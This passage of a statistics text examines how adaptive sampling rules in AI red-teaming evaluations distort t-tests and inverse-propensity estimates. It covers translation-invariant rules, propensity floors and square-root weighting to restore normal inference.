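with $D_A$ and $D_B$ now the final shares. If the shares are fixed numbers, $W_A(D_A)/D_A$ is normal with variance $1/D_A$, the same holds for B, and $T$ is standard normal. Under an adaptive rule, the shares depend on the walks. An early rise in $W_A$ brings A more runs, and an early dip brings it fewer. The numerator and the denominator are then related, and $T$ is in general not normal. This is the continuous version of what happened in the running example, where large early differences led to lopsided splits.

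Van den Akker and colleagues extend these results from the behaviour of sampling rules to the behaviour of tests. They prove that the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how well two sets of failure rates explain the data, converges together with the running totals. For 0/1 scores, the limit for local effects $m_k$ against no effects is

$$\sum_k \frac{m_kR_k(1)-\tfrac12m_k^2D_k(1)}{\sigma^2}.$$

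With fixed run counts, $D_k(1)$ is a constant, and this is the log-likelihood ratio for one normal observation per arm, which is why normal tests suit ordinary experiments. With adaptive counts, $D_k(1)$ is random and forms part of the evidence. In the resulting idealized problem, called the *limit experiment*, the analyst observes the continuous paths of $D_k$ and $R_k$. Tests in a large evaluation have counterparts in the limit experiment, so an analyst can study their error rates by simulating a few equations.

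The theorems assume that propensities change continuously with the data. Wager and Xu point out that their convergence result does not cover epsilon-greedy or ordinary UCB, because these rules have sharp cutoffs.

### Translation invariance

$R_k$ contains scores with the common failure rate subtracted, but an evaluator does not know that rate, so a real sampling rule works with raw scores. Wager and Xu first assume that all arms have means close to zero. They then note that the results carry over to any other common level if adding a constant to every outcome would not change the rule's choices.

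This property is *translation invariance*. Adding $c$ to each outcome raises an arm's accumulated total by $c$ for every run on that arm. In terms of the run shares $d=(d_1,\dots,d_K)$ and accumulated outcomes $r=(r_1,\dots,r_K)$, the exact condition is therefore

$$\psi_k(d,\;r+c\,d)=\psi_k(d,\;r)\qquad\text{for every arm }k\text{ and every constant }c,$$

whatever the values of $d$ and $r$. Any rule that uses only run counts and differences between observed rates satisfies it. A plain softmax does, and so do epsilon-greedy and UCB.

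Luce's rule, a model of human choice that Wager and Xu include among their examples, fails the condition. It picks each arm with a probability proportional to its accumulated payoff, so in red-teaming it would choose attacks in proportion to their past successes. If attack A has worked 6 times and attack B 3 times in 50 runs each, A's propensity is 67%. If both observed rates were 50 percentage points higher, at 31 and 28 successes, A's propensity would be 53%. A softmax with temperature 0.1 gives A about 65% in both cases.

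To prove that invariance removes the common level, take two arms with a gap of zero and write every outcome as $p$ plus noise, where the noise has the same distribution for all values of $p$. Before the first run, the propensities cannot depend on $p$. Suppose that two evaluations with different values of $p$ have had the same allocations and the same noise up to some point. Their outcomes differ only by a constant, so an invariant rule gives them the same propensities for the next run. By induction, the distribution of the sequence of allocations does not depend on $p$. The common level $p$ also cancels from $\hat p_A-\hat p_B$, and a constant shift does not change a standard deviation. $T$ therefore depends only on the noise and the allocations, and its null distribution is the same for every $p$.

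This argument holds at any budget and does not need continuous propensities, but it does need the assumption about noise. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, as van den Akker and colleagues stress. A rule can react to the common failure rate and still produce a t-statistic whose null distribution does not depend on that rate in large samples. For some weighted statistics, this independence holds under any rule that keeps all propensities away from zero.

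### A known distribution that is still not normal

Translation invariance makes the null distribution the same at every common level, but does not make it normal. Van den Akker and colleagues show both points by simulating the limiting equations in 200 time steps, with 20,000 replications. They set both arms to a common level of either 0 or 50, measured in units of one run's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. Under a translation-invariant version of Thompson sampling, the run shares and the t-statistic each had essentially the same distribution at both levels, and the t-statistic was clearly non-normal at both. Under classical Thompson sampling, moving from 0 to 50 substantially changed both distributions.

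The classical rule reacts to the level because it assumes a normal prior centred on zero. It estimates arm $k$'s level as $R_k/(D_k+b^2)$, which pulls little-tested arms towards zero more strongly than well-tested ones. The simulations use $b^2=1/400$. If both arms have an observed average of 50, one after half of the budget and the other after 1%, the rule estimates the first at 49.8 and the second at 40. The little-tested arm then has about a 14% chance of getting the next run, compared with 50% at a common level of 0. At the high level, an arm that falls behind in runs therefore tends to stay behind.

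The t-statistic is not normal even under the invariant rule, so ±1.96 is the wrong cutoff and an evaluator has to find the right one by simulation. Invariance makes this feasible with two arms because the same cutoff works for every common failure rate. Van den Akker and colleagues took cutoffs from the limiting equations and applied them to evaluations with 50 to 500 runs under three invariant rules. The t-test's false-positive rate was between 4.6% and 5.2%. At 200 runs, null distributions closely matched their limits, even when the outcomes had heavy-tailed noise.

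More exploration does not solve the problem by itself. *Exploration sampling* replaces the Thompson propensities $\psi_k$ with values proportional to $\psi_k(1-\psi_k)$, which moves runs away from the current leader. In simulations with four equal arms, the t-statistic for two of them remained clearly non-normal. With only two arms, $\psi_A(1-\psi_A)$ and $\psi_B(1-\psi_B)$ are equal, so the rule always splits runs evenly. The ordinary test is then valid, but the evaluation is no longer adaptive.

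### Invariant versions of the usual rules

The observed rate of a barely tested arm is unstable, and that of an untested arm does not exist. Programmers often deal with this by adding a small constant to the number of runs in the denominator. This pulls the estimate towards zero, so it breaks translation invariance in the same way as the classical prior. Van den Akker and colleagues stabilize the difference between two arms instead. For arms $k$ and $j$ they use

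$$\tau_{k,j}=\frac{d_jr_k-d_kr_j}{\max(d_kd_j,\;\kappa)},$$

with a small constant $\kappa>0$. Once $d_kd_j$ exceeds $\kappa$, this is simply the difference between the two averages. Before that, the larger denominator keeps it close to zero. Adding $c$ to every outcome adds $c\,d_jd_k$ to the first term of the numerator and subtracts the same amount through the second, so $\tau_{k,j}$ does not change at any stage.

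With more than two arms, the score of arm $k$ is the average of its differences from all $K$ arms, counting zero for the difference from itself. The paper builds four sampling rules from these scores:

- The invariant softmax chooses arms with probabilities proportional to $e^{\alpha\Gamma_k}$, where $\Gamma_k$ is the score and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rule reacts.
- The invariant UCB rule adds a bonus of $\lambda/\sqrt{\max(d_k,\kappa)}$ to each score and then applies the same softmax, which also removes the sharp cutoff of ordinary UCB.
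- Invariant Thompson sampling places its prior on how far each arm lies from the average of all arms. It never needs a prior for the common level. Wager and Xu had already studied such a rule for two arms.
- Invariant exploration sampling reweights these Thompson propensities as described above.

With two arms, a flat prior and enough runs on both arms, the Thompson version gives A a propensity of $\Phi(U)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $U$ is the current difference in observed rates divided by its standard error. In the earlier example of 18 failures against 12, A's propensity is 0.91, almost the same as under ordinary Thompson sampling.

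An invariant rule could be a poor choice if it found far fewer failures. Van den Akker and colleagues tested this with four arms, one of which had a mean one standard deviation above the others. They measured the payoff each rule lost over 150 runs by testing the wrong arms. The invariant softmax, UCB and Thompson rules lost about 19, 15 and 20.5 units, whatever the common mean. A greedy rule, a UCB rule and a Thompson rule without invariance lost 21, 13 and 20 at a common mean of 0, and 62, 55 and 35 at a common mean of 10. The invariant UCB rule therefore did slightly worse than the ordinary UCB rule at a common mean of 0, the latter's most favourable case, but all three invariant rules did much better when the common mean was far from the value built into the other rules.

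### The effect of a third arm

The proof for two arms relied on the common level being the only part of the failure rates that can vary when the gap is zero. If the evaluator also tests a variant C, the comparison between A and B has a second nuisance parameter, the difference between C's failure rate and theirs. Subtracting a constant from all outcomes does not remove this difference.

A variation on the running example shows how C can affect the test. Each of the three variants gets 50 early runs. The evaluator then stops running the variant with the lowest observed failure rate and applies the rule from the running example to the other two. This procedure uses only ranks and a standardized difference, so it does not react to the common failure rate. A and B both fail on 30% of runs.

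If C almost never fails, A and B are always the top two, and the t-test between them has the 6.7% false-positive rate of the running example. If C fails on 90% of runs, it gets about 891 of the later 900 runs and whichever of A and B is ahead gets about nine, so A and B always finish with 59 and 50 runs, in one order or the other. Because this pair of counts never changes, the false-positive rate is 5.0% in large-sample theory. The null distribution for A against B therefore depends on C's failure rate, even though C is not part of the comparison.

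Van den Akker and colleagues found the same kind of dependence with four arms under their invariant UCB rule. They gave arms 1, 2 and 4 equal means and set arm 3's mean 0, 5 or 10 units higher. In an evaluation with 1,000 runs and failure rates near 30%, 5 units would be about 7 percentage points and 10 units about 14. As arm 3's mean rose, the other arms received fewer runs, and the null distribution of the t-statistic for arms 1 and 2 changed substantially.

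A sampling rule that looks for the most failure-prone arm has to react when one arm fails more than the rest, so no redesign can avoid this problem without defeating the rule's purpose. Estimating C's distance and then simulating a cutoff does not fully solve the problem either. At gaps near $1/\sqrt n$, the error of the estimate is about as large as the distance itself, and it does not shrink relative to that distance as the budget grows. With more than two arms, the evaluator has to change the test statistic, and the paper offers a weighted one. This matters for most red-teaming, which rarely involves only two attack families.

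### Thompson sampling with rare failures

Thompson sampling usually starts from a Beta(1,1) distribution, which is centred at 50%, so the rule is not translation invariant. The mean of an arm's distribution is 1/12, or 8.3%, after 10 runs without a failure, and 1/202, or 0.5%, after 200. Both observed rates are zero, but the rule's estimate is far higher for the less-tested arm.

The table gives the propensity of arm A after 10 runs when arm B has had 200 runs with the same observed failure rate.

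| Observed failure rate on both arms | Failures on A (10 runs) | Failures on B (200 runs) | Propensity of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 10% | 1 | 20 | 68% |
| 30% | 3 | 60 | 56% |
| 50% | 5 | 100 | 50% |
| 100% | 10 | 200 | 5% |

An invariant rule of the form $\Phi(U)$ would sample each arm with probability 50% whenever the two rates are equal and $U$ is defined. The Beta prior shifts sampling toward the less-tested arm when failures are rare and toward the more-tested arm when they are common.

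The two extremes have exact solutions. If no run ever fails, the propensity of A is

$$\frac{n_B+1}{n_A+n_B+2},$$

so whichever arm has fewer runs is more likely to get the next one, and the split approaches 50:50. If every run fails, the propensity of A is $(n_A+1)/(n_A+n_B+2)$. This is the rule of a Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back together with another of the same colour. Every final split is then equally likely, from one arm getting all the runs to the other getting them all. Kalvit and Zeevi's simulations of Thompson sampling show both patterns, an even split and one that can land almost anywhere, for arms that are identical in each case.

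The prior makes the allocation more balanced for a well-defended model with few failures, which is safer for a t-test, but less balanced for a weak model that fails on nearly every run. A cutoff that the evaluator simulates at a common failure rate of 50% may not suit either model.

The dependence fades as evidence accumulates. Fan and Glynn prove that, for a family of outcome distributions that includes 0/1 scores, the effect of a fixed prior disappears in the limit. Their theorem requires a short initial phase with fixed propensities and a prior confined to an interval that excludes the extreme rates of 0 and 1. The limiting propensity is the chance that arm $k$ has the largest value of

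$$\frac{\sigma W_k(D_k)}{D_k}+m_k+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{D_k}}N_k,$$

where the $N_k$ are independent standard normal draws. At a gap of zero, the $m_k$ are equal and drop out of the comparison. The remaining terms all contain $\sigma$, so it makes no difference to which arm comes out on top. In large evaluations with two equal arms, this form of Thompson sampling therefore gives the t-statistic the same null distribution at every common failure rate strictly between 0 and 1, although the rule is not translation invariant at any finite budget. It is a concrete case in which the condition of van den Akker and colleagues is not necessary.

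The prior has a lasting effect in their simulations because its weight grows with the budget $n$. It counts for $n/400$ runs, or 2.5 runs in an evaluation of 1,000. A Beta(1,1) prior, by contrast, counts for two runs however large the budget is.

How soon the prior stops mattering depends more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. If both arms fail on 0.5% of runs, an evaluation with 1,000 runs will record only about five failures by the end. After 50 runs on each arm, a single failure on A and none on B raises A's propensity from 50% to 75%. At observed rates near 30%, a lead of one failure (16 against 15) would raise it only to about 58%. Part of this difference is reasonable, since one extra failure is stronger evidence when failures are rare.

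### The noise level also depends on the failure rate

Even a rule that uses only differences in observed rates can react to the common failure rate when outcomes are binary. A single run has variance $p(1-p)$, so changing the failure rate also changes the noise. Adding a constant to every score would leave the noise unchanged, but the scores would no longer all be 0 or 1. Van den Akker and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not carry over to binary outcomes. The limiting equations still describe this case accurately if the failure rate is known. The researchers simulated two arms that both fail on 40% of runs, with a budget of 200 and equal propensities for the first fifth of the budget. The distribution of the t-statistic was almost indistinguishable from its limit.

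The following derivation, which goes beyond their paper, shows how the common rate enters and how to remove it. Consider a softmax on the raw difference between two observed rates, $\psi_A=1/(1+e^{-(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)/\tau})$. At a gap of zero, the difference is approximately $\sigma Z/\sqrt n$, with

$$Z=\frac{W_A(D_A)}{D_A}-\frac{W_B(D_B)}{D_B}.$$

The propensity is therefore

$$\psi_A\approx\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\tau\sqrt n}\,Z\right)}.$$

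The factor in front of $Z$ determines how strongly the rule reacts to chance differences, and it depends on $p$. After 50 runs on each arm, a lead of one standard error is about 9.2 percentage points if both arms fail on 30% of runs and 2.8 points if both fail on 2%. These two leads are equally likely to arise by chance, but with $\tau=0.1$ the rule gives the leading arm a propensity of 71% in the first case and 57% in the second.

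To remove $p$, the evaluator can divide the difference by its standard error before applying the softmax. The standard error is approximately $\sigma\sqrt{1/D_A+1/D_B}/\sqrt n$, so

$$\psi_A=\frac{1}{1+e^{-aU}},\qquad U\approx\frac{Z}{\sqrt{1/D_A+1/D_B}},$$

where the evaluator chooses the constant $a$. Nothing in this propensity depends on $\sigma$. The equations for the run shares then contain only $W_A$ and $W_B$, and so does the limit of $T$, which means that its null distribution is the same at every common failure rate strictly between 0 and 1. Invariant Thompson sampling in the form $\Phi(U)$ has the same property if $U$ uses the standard error estimated from the data. If it instead assumes a fixed noise level, as the version in the paper does with a variance of one, the dependence on $p$ comes back.

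To gauge the size of the effect, suppose a two-stage evaluation has a budget of 10,000 runs and splits the first 1,000 evenly between the arms. A softmax with $\tau=0.01$ on the raw difference then sets a single propensity for the remaining 9,000. By the same large-sample calculation as for the running example, the t-test with the usual cutoff of 1.96 has a false-positive rate of about 6.8% if both arms fail on 30% of runs and about 5.4% if both fail on 2%. With a standardized difference and $a=2.9$, the rate is about 6.8% in both cases. Standardizing therefore lets a single simulated cutoff correct the test at either failure rate, although the false-positive rate with the usual cutoff is still above 5%.

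This correction requires a usable estimate of the standard error. If neither arm has produced a failure yet, the estimate is zero and $U$ is undefined, so the evaluator needs an initial phase with fixed propensities long enough to produce failures on both arms. With only a few failures, the observed rates are also skewed and change in noticeable steps, and the skewness also depends on $p$. At a common failure rate of 0.5%, 500 runs on each arm produce an average of 2.5 failures per arm, too few for the normal approximation used in this derivation.

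## Inverse-propensity estimates: correct on average but not normal

Evaluators often have to work with scores that a red-teaming tool has already collected, when it is too late to choose a better sampling rule. If the tool recorded its propensities, they can still correct for the uneven sampling. *Inverse-propensity weighting* (IPW) divides each score by the probability of having tested that arm, so a failure on an arm with a 1% chance of being tested counts a hundred times. This removes the bias in the observed failure rates, but the estimate can be very noisy, and its distribution is often not normal.

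### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let $A_t$ be the arm tested in run $t$, $Y_t$ its score and $g_t$ the propensity of arm $k$ in that run. The IPW estimate of arm $k$'s failure rate is

$$\hat p_k^{\,\mathrm{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}X_t,\qquad X_t=\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=k\}\,Y_t}{g_t},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{A_t=k\}$ is 1 if run $t$ tests arm $k$ and 0 otherwise. Given everything before run $t$, the rule picks arm $k$ with probability $g_t$, and the model then fails with probability $p_k$. Therefore

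$$E[X_t\mid\text{past}]=g_t\cdot p_k\cdot\frac1{g_t}=p_k,$$

$$E\big[\hat p_k^{\,\mathrm{IPW}}\big]=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}E\big[E[X_t\mid\text{past}]\big]=p_k.$$

The proof works at any budget and for any rule with known, positive propensities. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* that the proof depends on dividing by $n$, which is fixed in advance. The plain average divides by $n_k$, which depends on the scores.

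*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (Li and Zhao, 2026) treats the outcome each arm would produce in each run as fixed, so only the choice of arm is random. IPW then gives an unbiased estimate of an arm's average outcome over all $n$ runs, even if later prompts are harder than earlier ones. This unbiasedness also makes IPW useful for estimating the average failure rate of a prompt pool.

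In the running example, variant A ends with only 59 runs if it falls more than one standard error behind early on. In those evaluations, its plain average is about 24% instead of 30%, because 50 of the 59 scores come from the unlucky early phase. Its IPW estimate averages 29.3%, because the early phase has a weight of only 10%. Evaluations in which A gets ahead offset the remaining 0.7-point shortfall.

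Unbiasedness describes the average over many repeated evaluations, but constructing a confidence interval also requires knowing how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) explains that weighting corrects the mean, but a normal limit generally also requires the inverse propensities to stabilize, because they determine the variance.

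### The variance for binary failures

With 0/1 scores, $X_t$ equals $1/g$ with probability $gp$ and zero otherwise. Its square therefore has expectation $gp/g^2=p/g$, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_t\mid\text{past})=\frac pg-p^2.$$

At a failure rate of 30%, this is 0.51 for $g=0.5$, 0.21 for $g=0.99$ and 29.9 for $g=0.01$. The errors of different runs are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. If the evaluator assigns the first 100 runs by coin flip, the neglected variant's IPW estimate has a standard deviation of

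$$\frac{\sqrt{100\times0.51+900\times29.9}}{1000}\approx0.164,$$

or about 16 percentage points. A plain average of 59 runs has a standard deviation of 6 points. Even after adding the plain average's bias in these evaluations, its typical error is about 8 points.

Over all evaluations, including those where A is ahead or the split is even, the typical error for A is about 6.8 points with IPW and 3.5 with the plain average. More than 90% of the IPW variance comes from the 16% of evaluations in which A is neglected.

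A standard deviation does not fully describe this estimate. Each later failure on the neglected variant adds $1/(0.01\times1000)$, or 10 percentage points, and an evaluation has 2.7 such failures on average. About one in 15 of these evaluations has none, which leaves the estimate at about 2%. The usual standard error, computed from the spread of the $X_t$, is then also tiny, so the evaluator would report an interval of roughly 1% to 4% for a variant that fails on 30% of runs.

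Rare failures make this worse. If an arm has a true failure rate of 2% and a propensity of 0.01 for 900 runs, about five in six evaluations will record no failure on it in that phase. In the others, the estimate will be 10% or more. The estimates still average to the true rate, but almost none of them are close to it.

### Subtracting a prediction

Part of this noise comes from the random allocation rather than the model's behaviour. If an arm fails on every run, its plain average is exactly 1, but the IPW estimate still varies because the number of times the rule picks the arm is random.

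*Augmented* IPW reduces this noise by weighting only the difference between a score and a prediction $\hat m_t$ of the arm's failure rate:

$$X_t^{\mathrm{aug}}=\hat m_t+\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_t=k\}}{g_t}\,(Y_t-\hat m_t).$$

The prediction may use only earlier runs, for example the arm's observed rate so far. It does not have to be accurate for the estimate to be unbiased. Given the past, the second term averages $p_k-\hat m_t$, so any error in the prediction cancels. For a given prediction $m$, the variance of one run is

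$$\frac{p(1-p)+(p-m)^2}{g}-(p-m)^2,$$

which equals the ordinary IPW variance at $m=0$ and falls to $p(1-p)/g$ at $m=p$.

At small propensities, an accurate prediction therefore removes a share of the variance about equal to the failure rate. That share is 90% for an arm that fails on 90% of runs, but only 2% for a well-defended model that fails on 2% of runs. In the running example it is 30%, which reduces the neglected variant's standard deviation from 16 to 14 points.

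A prediction that also uses the text of the prompt could do better by identifying which runs will fail. Li and Zhao's results cover such predictions from black-box machine-learning models and don't require the predictions to converge.

A simpler alternative is to divide by the total weight instead of by $n$:

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{\sum_t \mathbf 1\{A_t=k\}\,Y_t/g_t}{\sum_t \mathbf 1\{A_t=k\}/g_t}.$$

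In large samples, this estimate has the same variance as augmented IPW with a perfect prediction. Unlike the ordinary IPW estimate, it cannot exceed 100%. But it is not exactly unbiased, because its denominator is random.

### A mixture of two normals

The explore-then-commit experiment of Bibaut and Kallus shows how normality fails. Two arms have scores with the same mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The experimenter splits the first $t_0$ runs evenly at random. After that, the arm that was ahead has propensity $1-\varepsilon$ and the other has $\varepsilon$. Because $t_0$ stays fixed while the budget $n$ grows, the early scores make up a vanishing share of the data.

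Given its propensity $g$, one term of arm 1's IPW estimate has second moment $(1+\mu^2)/g$ and therefore variance

$$\frac{1+\mu^2}{g}-\mu^2.$$

For $\mu=0$ this is $1/g$. Arm 1 is equally likely to be ahead or behind after the early phase, and its propensity never changes after that. In the limit,

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\hat\mu_1^{\,\mathrm{IPW}}-\mu\big)\;\to\;\tfrac12\,N\!\left(0,\tfrac1{1-\varepsilon}\right)+\tfrac12\,N\!\left(0,\tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

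The right-hand side is a mixture, so half of all experiments follow the first curve and half follow the second. Bibaut and Kallus correctly state the conditional variances for a mean of zero as $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ and $1/\varepsilon$, but their printed limit has variances of $2+(1-\varepsilon)^2/2$ and $2+\varepsilon^2/2$, which do not follow from those conditional variances.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two variances are about 1 and 100. A 95% interval built from the overall standard deviation, about 7.1, would miss the true mean in 8% of experiments. It would almost never miss when arm 1 was ahead, but would miss 16% of the time when arm 1 was behind.

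As described earlier, the plain average of arm 1 stays normal in this experiment, but only if the analyst scales its error by $\sqrt{n_1}$. Scaled by $\sqrt n$, the error would follow the same mixture, because $n_1$ is close to either $(1-\varepsilon)n$ or $\varepsilon n$. The count $n_1$ measures the precision of the plain average, and the IPW estimate needs a similar measure.

The estimated gap between the two arms is already normal here. One arm has propensity $1-\varepsilon$ and the other $\varepsilon$ whichever is ahead, so the variance of the estimated gap is always the same. The running example lacks this symmetry because its later runs are split either evenly or 99:1. Each later run adds $p/(g_Ag_B)$ to the variance of the IPW estimate of the gap. This amount is 1.2 under the even split and 30.3 under the 99:1 split.

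### What dividing by the standard error repairs

The analyst can estimate the standard error from the observed terms,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(X_t-\hat p_k^{\,\mathrm{IPW}}\big)^2},$$

and divide the estimation error by it. In the explore-then-commit experiment with a fixed $t_0$, this works. The standard error is small when the arm was ahead and large when it was behind, so both halves of the mixture become standard normal.

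It stops working when exploration takes a fixed fraction of the budget. Hadad and colleagues use two arms whose scores are standard normal. The first half of the budget is split evenly at random, and in the second half the leader has a propensity of 0.9. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be the two arms' standardized early averages and $Z_3$ the standardized later noise on arm 1, all independent. The IPW statistic for arm 1, after division by its standard error, then approaches

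$$S=\frac{Z_1+\sqrt v\,Z_3}{\sqrt{1+v}},\qquad v=\begin{cases}0.56 & \text{if } Z_1>Z_2,\\ 5 & \text{if } Z_1<Z_2.\end{cases}$$

Arm 1's early scores have a large influence on $S$ if they are good but little if they are bad, because the later runs are then heavily weighted. As a result, $S$ averages about 0.11 instead of zero, even though the estimate itself is unbiased.

A two-sided test of arm 1's mean still has a false-positive rate of exactly 5% in the limit, because the errors in the two tails cancel. One-sided tests at the 5% level wrongly declare the mean too high about 5.9% of the time and too low about 4.1% of the time. In a million simulated experiments, Hadad and colleagues likewise found a relatively small departure from normality, and concluded that dividing by the standard error alone is not enough.

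Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, reports a more favourable result for the gap: the augmented estimate divided by its standard error becomes standard normal even if the variance never settles down. This cannot be true of every adaptive rule. Suppose the first half of the budget is split evenly, and the second half is split evenly again if the early difference $U$ is within one standard error and 90:10 otherwise. The statistic has the same form as the t-statistic in the running example,

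$$T=dU+\sqrt{1-d^2}\,N,$$

where $d^2$ is now 0.50 after a small early difference and 0.26 after a large one. Its variance is 0.89, and the usual cutoff gives about 3.9% false positives.

In the ordinary t-test, a lopsided split gives the early scores too much influence. IPW has the opposite error, because it weights later runs on the less-sampled arm so heavily that the early scores lose influence.

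More demanding simulations show larger departures from normality. Hadad and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on three arms for 100,000 runs, with a shrinking lower limit on the propensities. When the arms had equal means, the augmented statistic was far from normal even after division by its standard error. When one arm was clearly worse, its estimate was unbiased but had a very large error. By the end, the lower limit was about 0.0001, so a single run could get a weight of nearly 10,000.

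### The general limit for two arms

For rules that keep adapting, the limiting equations from the previous section give the distribution. van den Akker and colleagues analyse the version that divides by the total weight. At a gap of zero and with propensities bounded away from zero, they find

$$\sqrt n\,(\tilde p_A-\tilde p_B)\;\to\;\sigma\left(\int_0^1\frac{dB_A(s)}{\sqrt{\psi_A(s)}}-\int_0^1\frac{dB_B(s)}{\sqrt{\psi_B(s)}}\right),$$

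with the same propensities $\psi$, Brownian motions $B$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as in those equations.

Each small step of noise is multiplied by one over the square root of the current propensity. As with the t-statistic, an adaptive rule makes the propensities depend on earlier noise, so the total variance

$$\sigma^2\int_0^1\left(\frac1{\psi_A(s)}+\frac1{\psi_B(s)}\right)ds$$

is random and related to the result. In general, the limit is then not normal.

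In the simulations of van den Akker and colleagues, the IPW statistic was clearly non-normal under translation-invariant Thompson sampling. Simulated cutoffs were less accurate for it than for the t-test. With budgets of 50 to 500 runs and a nominal level of 5%, its false-positive rates ranged from 2.7% to 7.7%. The t-test with its own simulated cutoffs had more power under all three sampling rules they compared, so unbiasedness brought no advantage for comparing two arms.

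IPW estimates are normal under some allocation rules. Li and Zhao require the realized variance to be close to its expected value and no single run to dominate the sum. The first condition holds if the inverse propensities become predictable as the budget grows. It can also hold if propensities keep changing but depend only on recent results. For example, if an epsilon-greedy rule uses only the last 50 runs, an early lead soon stops affecting the allocation, so periods of high and low propensity average out over a long evaluation.

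### Propensities that are zero, deterministic or unrecorded

If an arm's propensity is zero, the weight is undefined and the run provides no information about that arm. Suppose the evaluator splits the first 100 runs evenly at random and sends the other 900 to variant A. The IPW sum for B then contains only terms from the first 100 runs but is divided by all 1,000, so the estimate is 3% on average when the true rate is 30%. The evaluator could estimate B's rate from the first 100 runs alone if the decision to use only those runs does not depend on the scores.

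An ordinary UCB rule never randomizes, so its propensities are all 0 or 1 and inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) cannot correct its estimates. The IPW formula gives $F_k/n$, the arm's failures divided by the whole budget, so an arm with a 30% failure rate and half the runs comes out at 15%. Dividing by the total weight instead of $n$ gives the plain average, which is biased. Hadad and colleagues mention a workaround that replaces the propensity with an estimate, such as the arm's share of past runs, but it does not guarantee a normal distribution.

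A wrong propensity biases the estimate in proportion to the error. If the logged propensity is 0.01 but the software used 0.02, the weighted scores average 60% instead of 30%. Saco therefore asks experimenters to log the probability used in the random draw, after any limits or overrides. Thompson sampling doesn't compute its propensities, so the evaluator has to save the state of the rule before each run and calculate them from it.

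Saco also suggests a basic check that groups the runs by recorded propensity and compares that propensity with the share of runs in each group that the arm received. Among 900 runs with a recorded propensity of 0.01, about nine should have tested the arm, so 18 would point to a fault. The check can find serious errors, but passing it doesn't prove that the log is correct.

### What a floor costs

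A *propensity floor* keeps every arm's probability above some minimum $\gamma$. Van den Akker and colleagues impose it by mixing the rule's own propensity $\tilde\psi_k$ with an even split over the $K$ arms:

$$\psi_k=(1-K\gamma)\,\tilde\psi_k+\gamma,\qquad 0<\gamma\le\frac1K.$$

The evaluator has to apply the floor before the random draw. Raising small propensities only in the analysis would reduce the noise but bring back bias. If the true propensity is 0.001 and the analyst divides by 0.01, the weighted score averages one tenth of the failure rate.

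The table gives standard deviations, in percentage points, for the neglected variant at different floors in the running example. The calculation for the plain average assumes a fixed number of runs.

| Floor | Later runs on the neglected variant | IPW | Augmented IPW with an accurate prediction | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
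| 0.10 | 90 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 0.25 | 225 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.50 | 450 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a floor of 0.25, the augmented estimate is about as precise as the plain average, but the search finds fewer failures. If one variant failed on 50% of runs and the other on 10%, the 900 later runs would produce about 446 failures with a floor of 0.01 and 360 with a floor of 0.25, provided the weaker variant was ahead after the early phase. With many arms, even a low floor diverts a large share of runs. For a library of 30 attacks, a floor of 0.01 sends at least 29% of runs to attacks other than the leading one.

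The floor may fall as the budget grows, but not too fast. For unweighted IPW, one of Li and Zhao's sufficient conditions is that the largest possible weight, $1/\gamma$, stays small compared with $\sqrt n$. With 1,000 runs, $\sqrt n$ is about 32, so a floor of 0.01, which allows weights of up to 100, is too low. With a million runs, $\sqrt n$ is 1,000 and the same floor is much safer. Methods that give less weight to runs with small propensities can work with a faster decline. Hadad and colleagues allow propensities to shrink like $t^{-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ below 1, and so does *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026).

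A constant floor limits the variance but does not make it predictable. If two arms are tied, chance can still determine which one is sampled at the floor rate for most of the evaluation, so the IPW estimate of either arm's rate has a mixture distribution. Hadad and colleagues address this by weighting each term by the square root of its propensity, so that the estimate has about the same variance in every run.

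## Weighted and batched tests that restore a normal distribution

Inverse-propensity estimates often lose their normal distribution because how noisy an evaluation is depends on which arm led early. An analyst who knows the propensities can remove this dependence by giving noisy runs less weight. Another method splits the data into batches and standardizes each batch before combining them. Both methods allow the usual cutoff of 1.96, but they tend to miss more real differences in failure rate than a t-test with a simulated cutoff.

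### Square-root weights

Given the past, one augmented IPW term $X_t^{\mathrm{aug}}$ for arm $k$ has variance $p_k(1-p_k)/g_t$ if its prediction is accurate. Hadad and colleagues multiply each term by a weight $h_t$ and divide by the total weight:

$$\hat p_k^{\,h}=\frac{\sum_t h_t X_t^{\mathrm{aug}}}{\sum_t h_t},\qquad h_t=\sqrt{\frac{g_t}{n}}.$$

The variance of $h_tX_t^{\mathrm{aug}}$ is then $h_t^2\,p_k(1-p_k)/g_t=p_k(1-p_k)/n$, which does not depend on the propensity. Over $n$ runs the total is $p_k(1-p_k)$ in every evaluation, whichever arm was ahead. The martingale central limit theorem requires this kind of predictable total, which plain IPW does not provide. Luedtke and van der Laan proposed weights of this type in 2016 for the related problem of estimating the value of the best treatment policy when several policies tie.

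Square-root weighting is a compromise between plain IPW and the plain average. In the running example, IPW weights a late score on the neglected variant 50 times as heavily as an early one, while square-root weighting reduces that factor to about seven. The standard deviation of the neglected variant's estimate falls from 13.8 percentage points under augmented IPW to about 9.0, compared with 6.0 for the plain average. The estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, but the bias disappears in large samples.

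Hadad and colleagues prove that the estimate divided by its standard error becomes standard normal under these conditions:

- The effective number of runs on the arm grows without limit.
- The sum of $h_t^2/g_t$ approaches its expected value, which square-root weights guarantee at every budget.
- No small group of runs dominates the sum.
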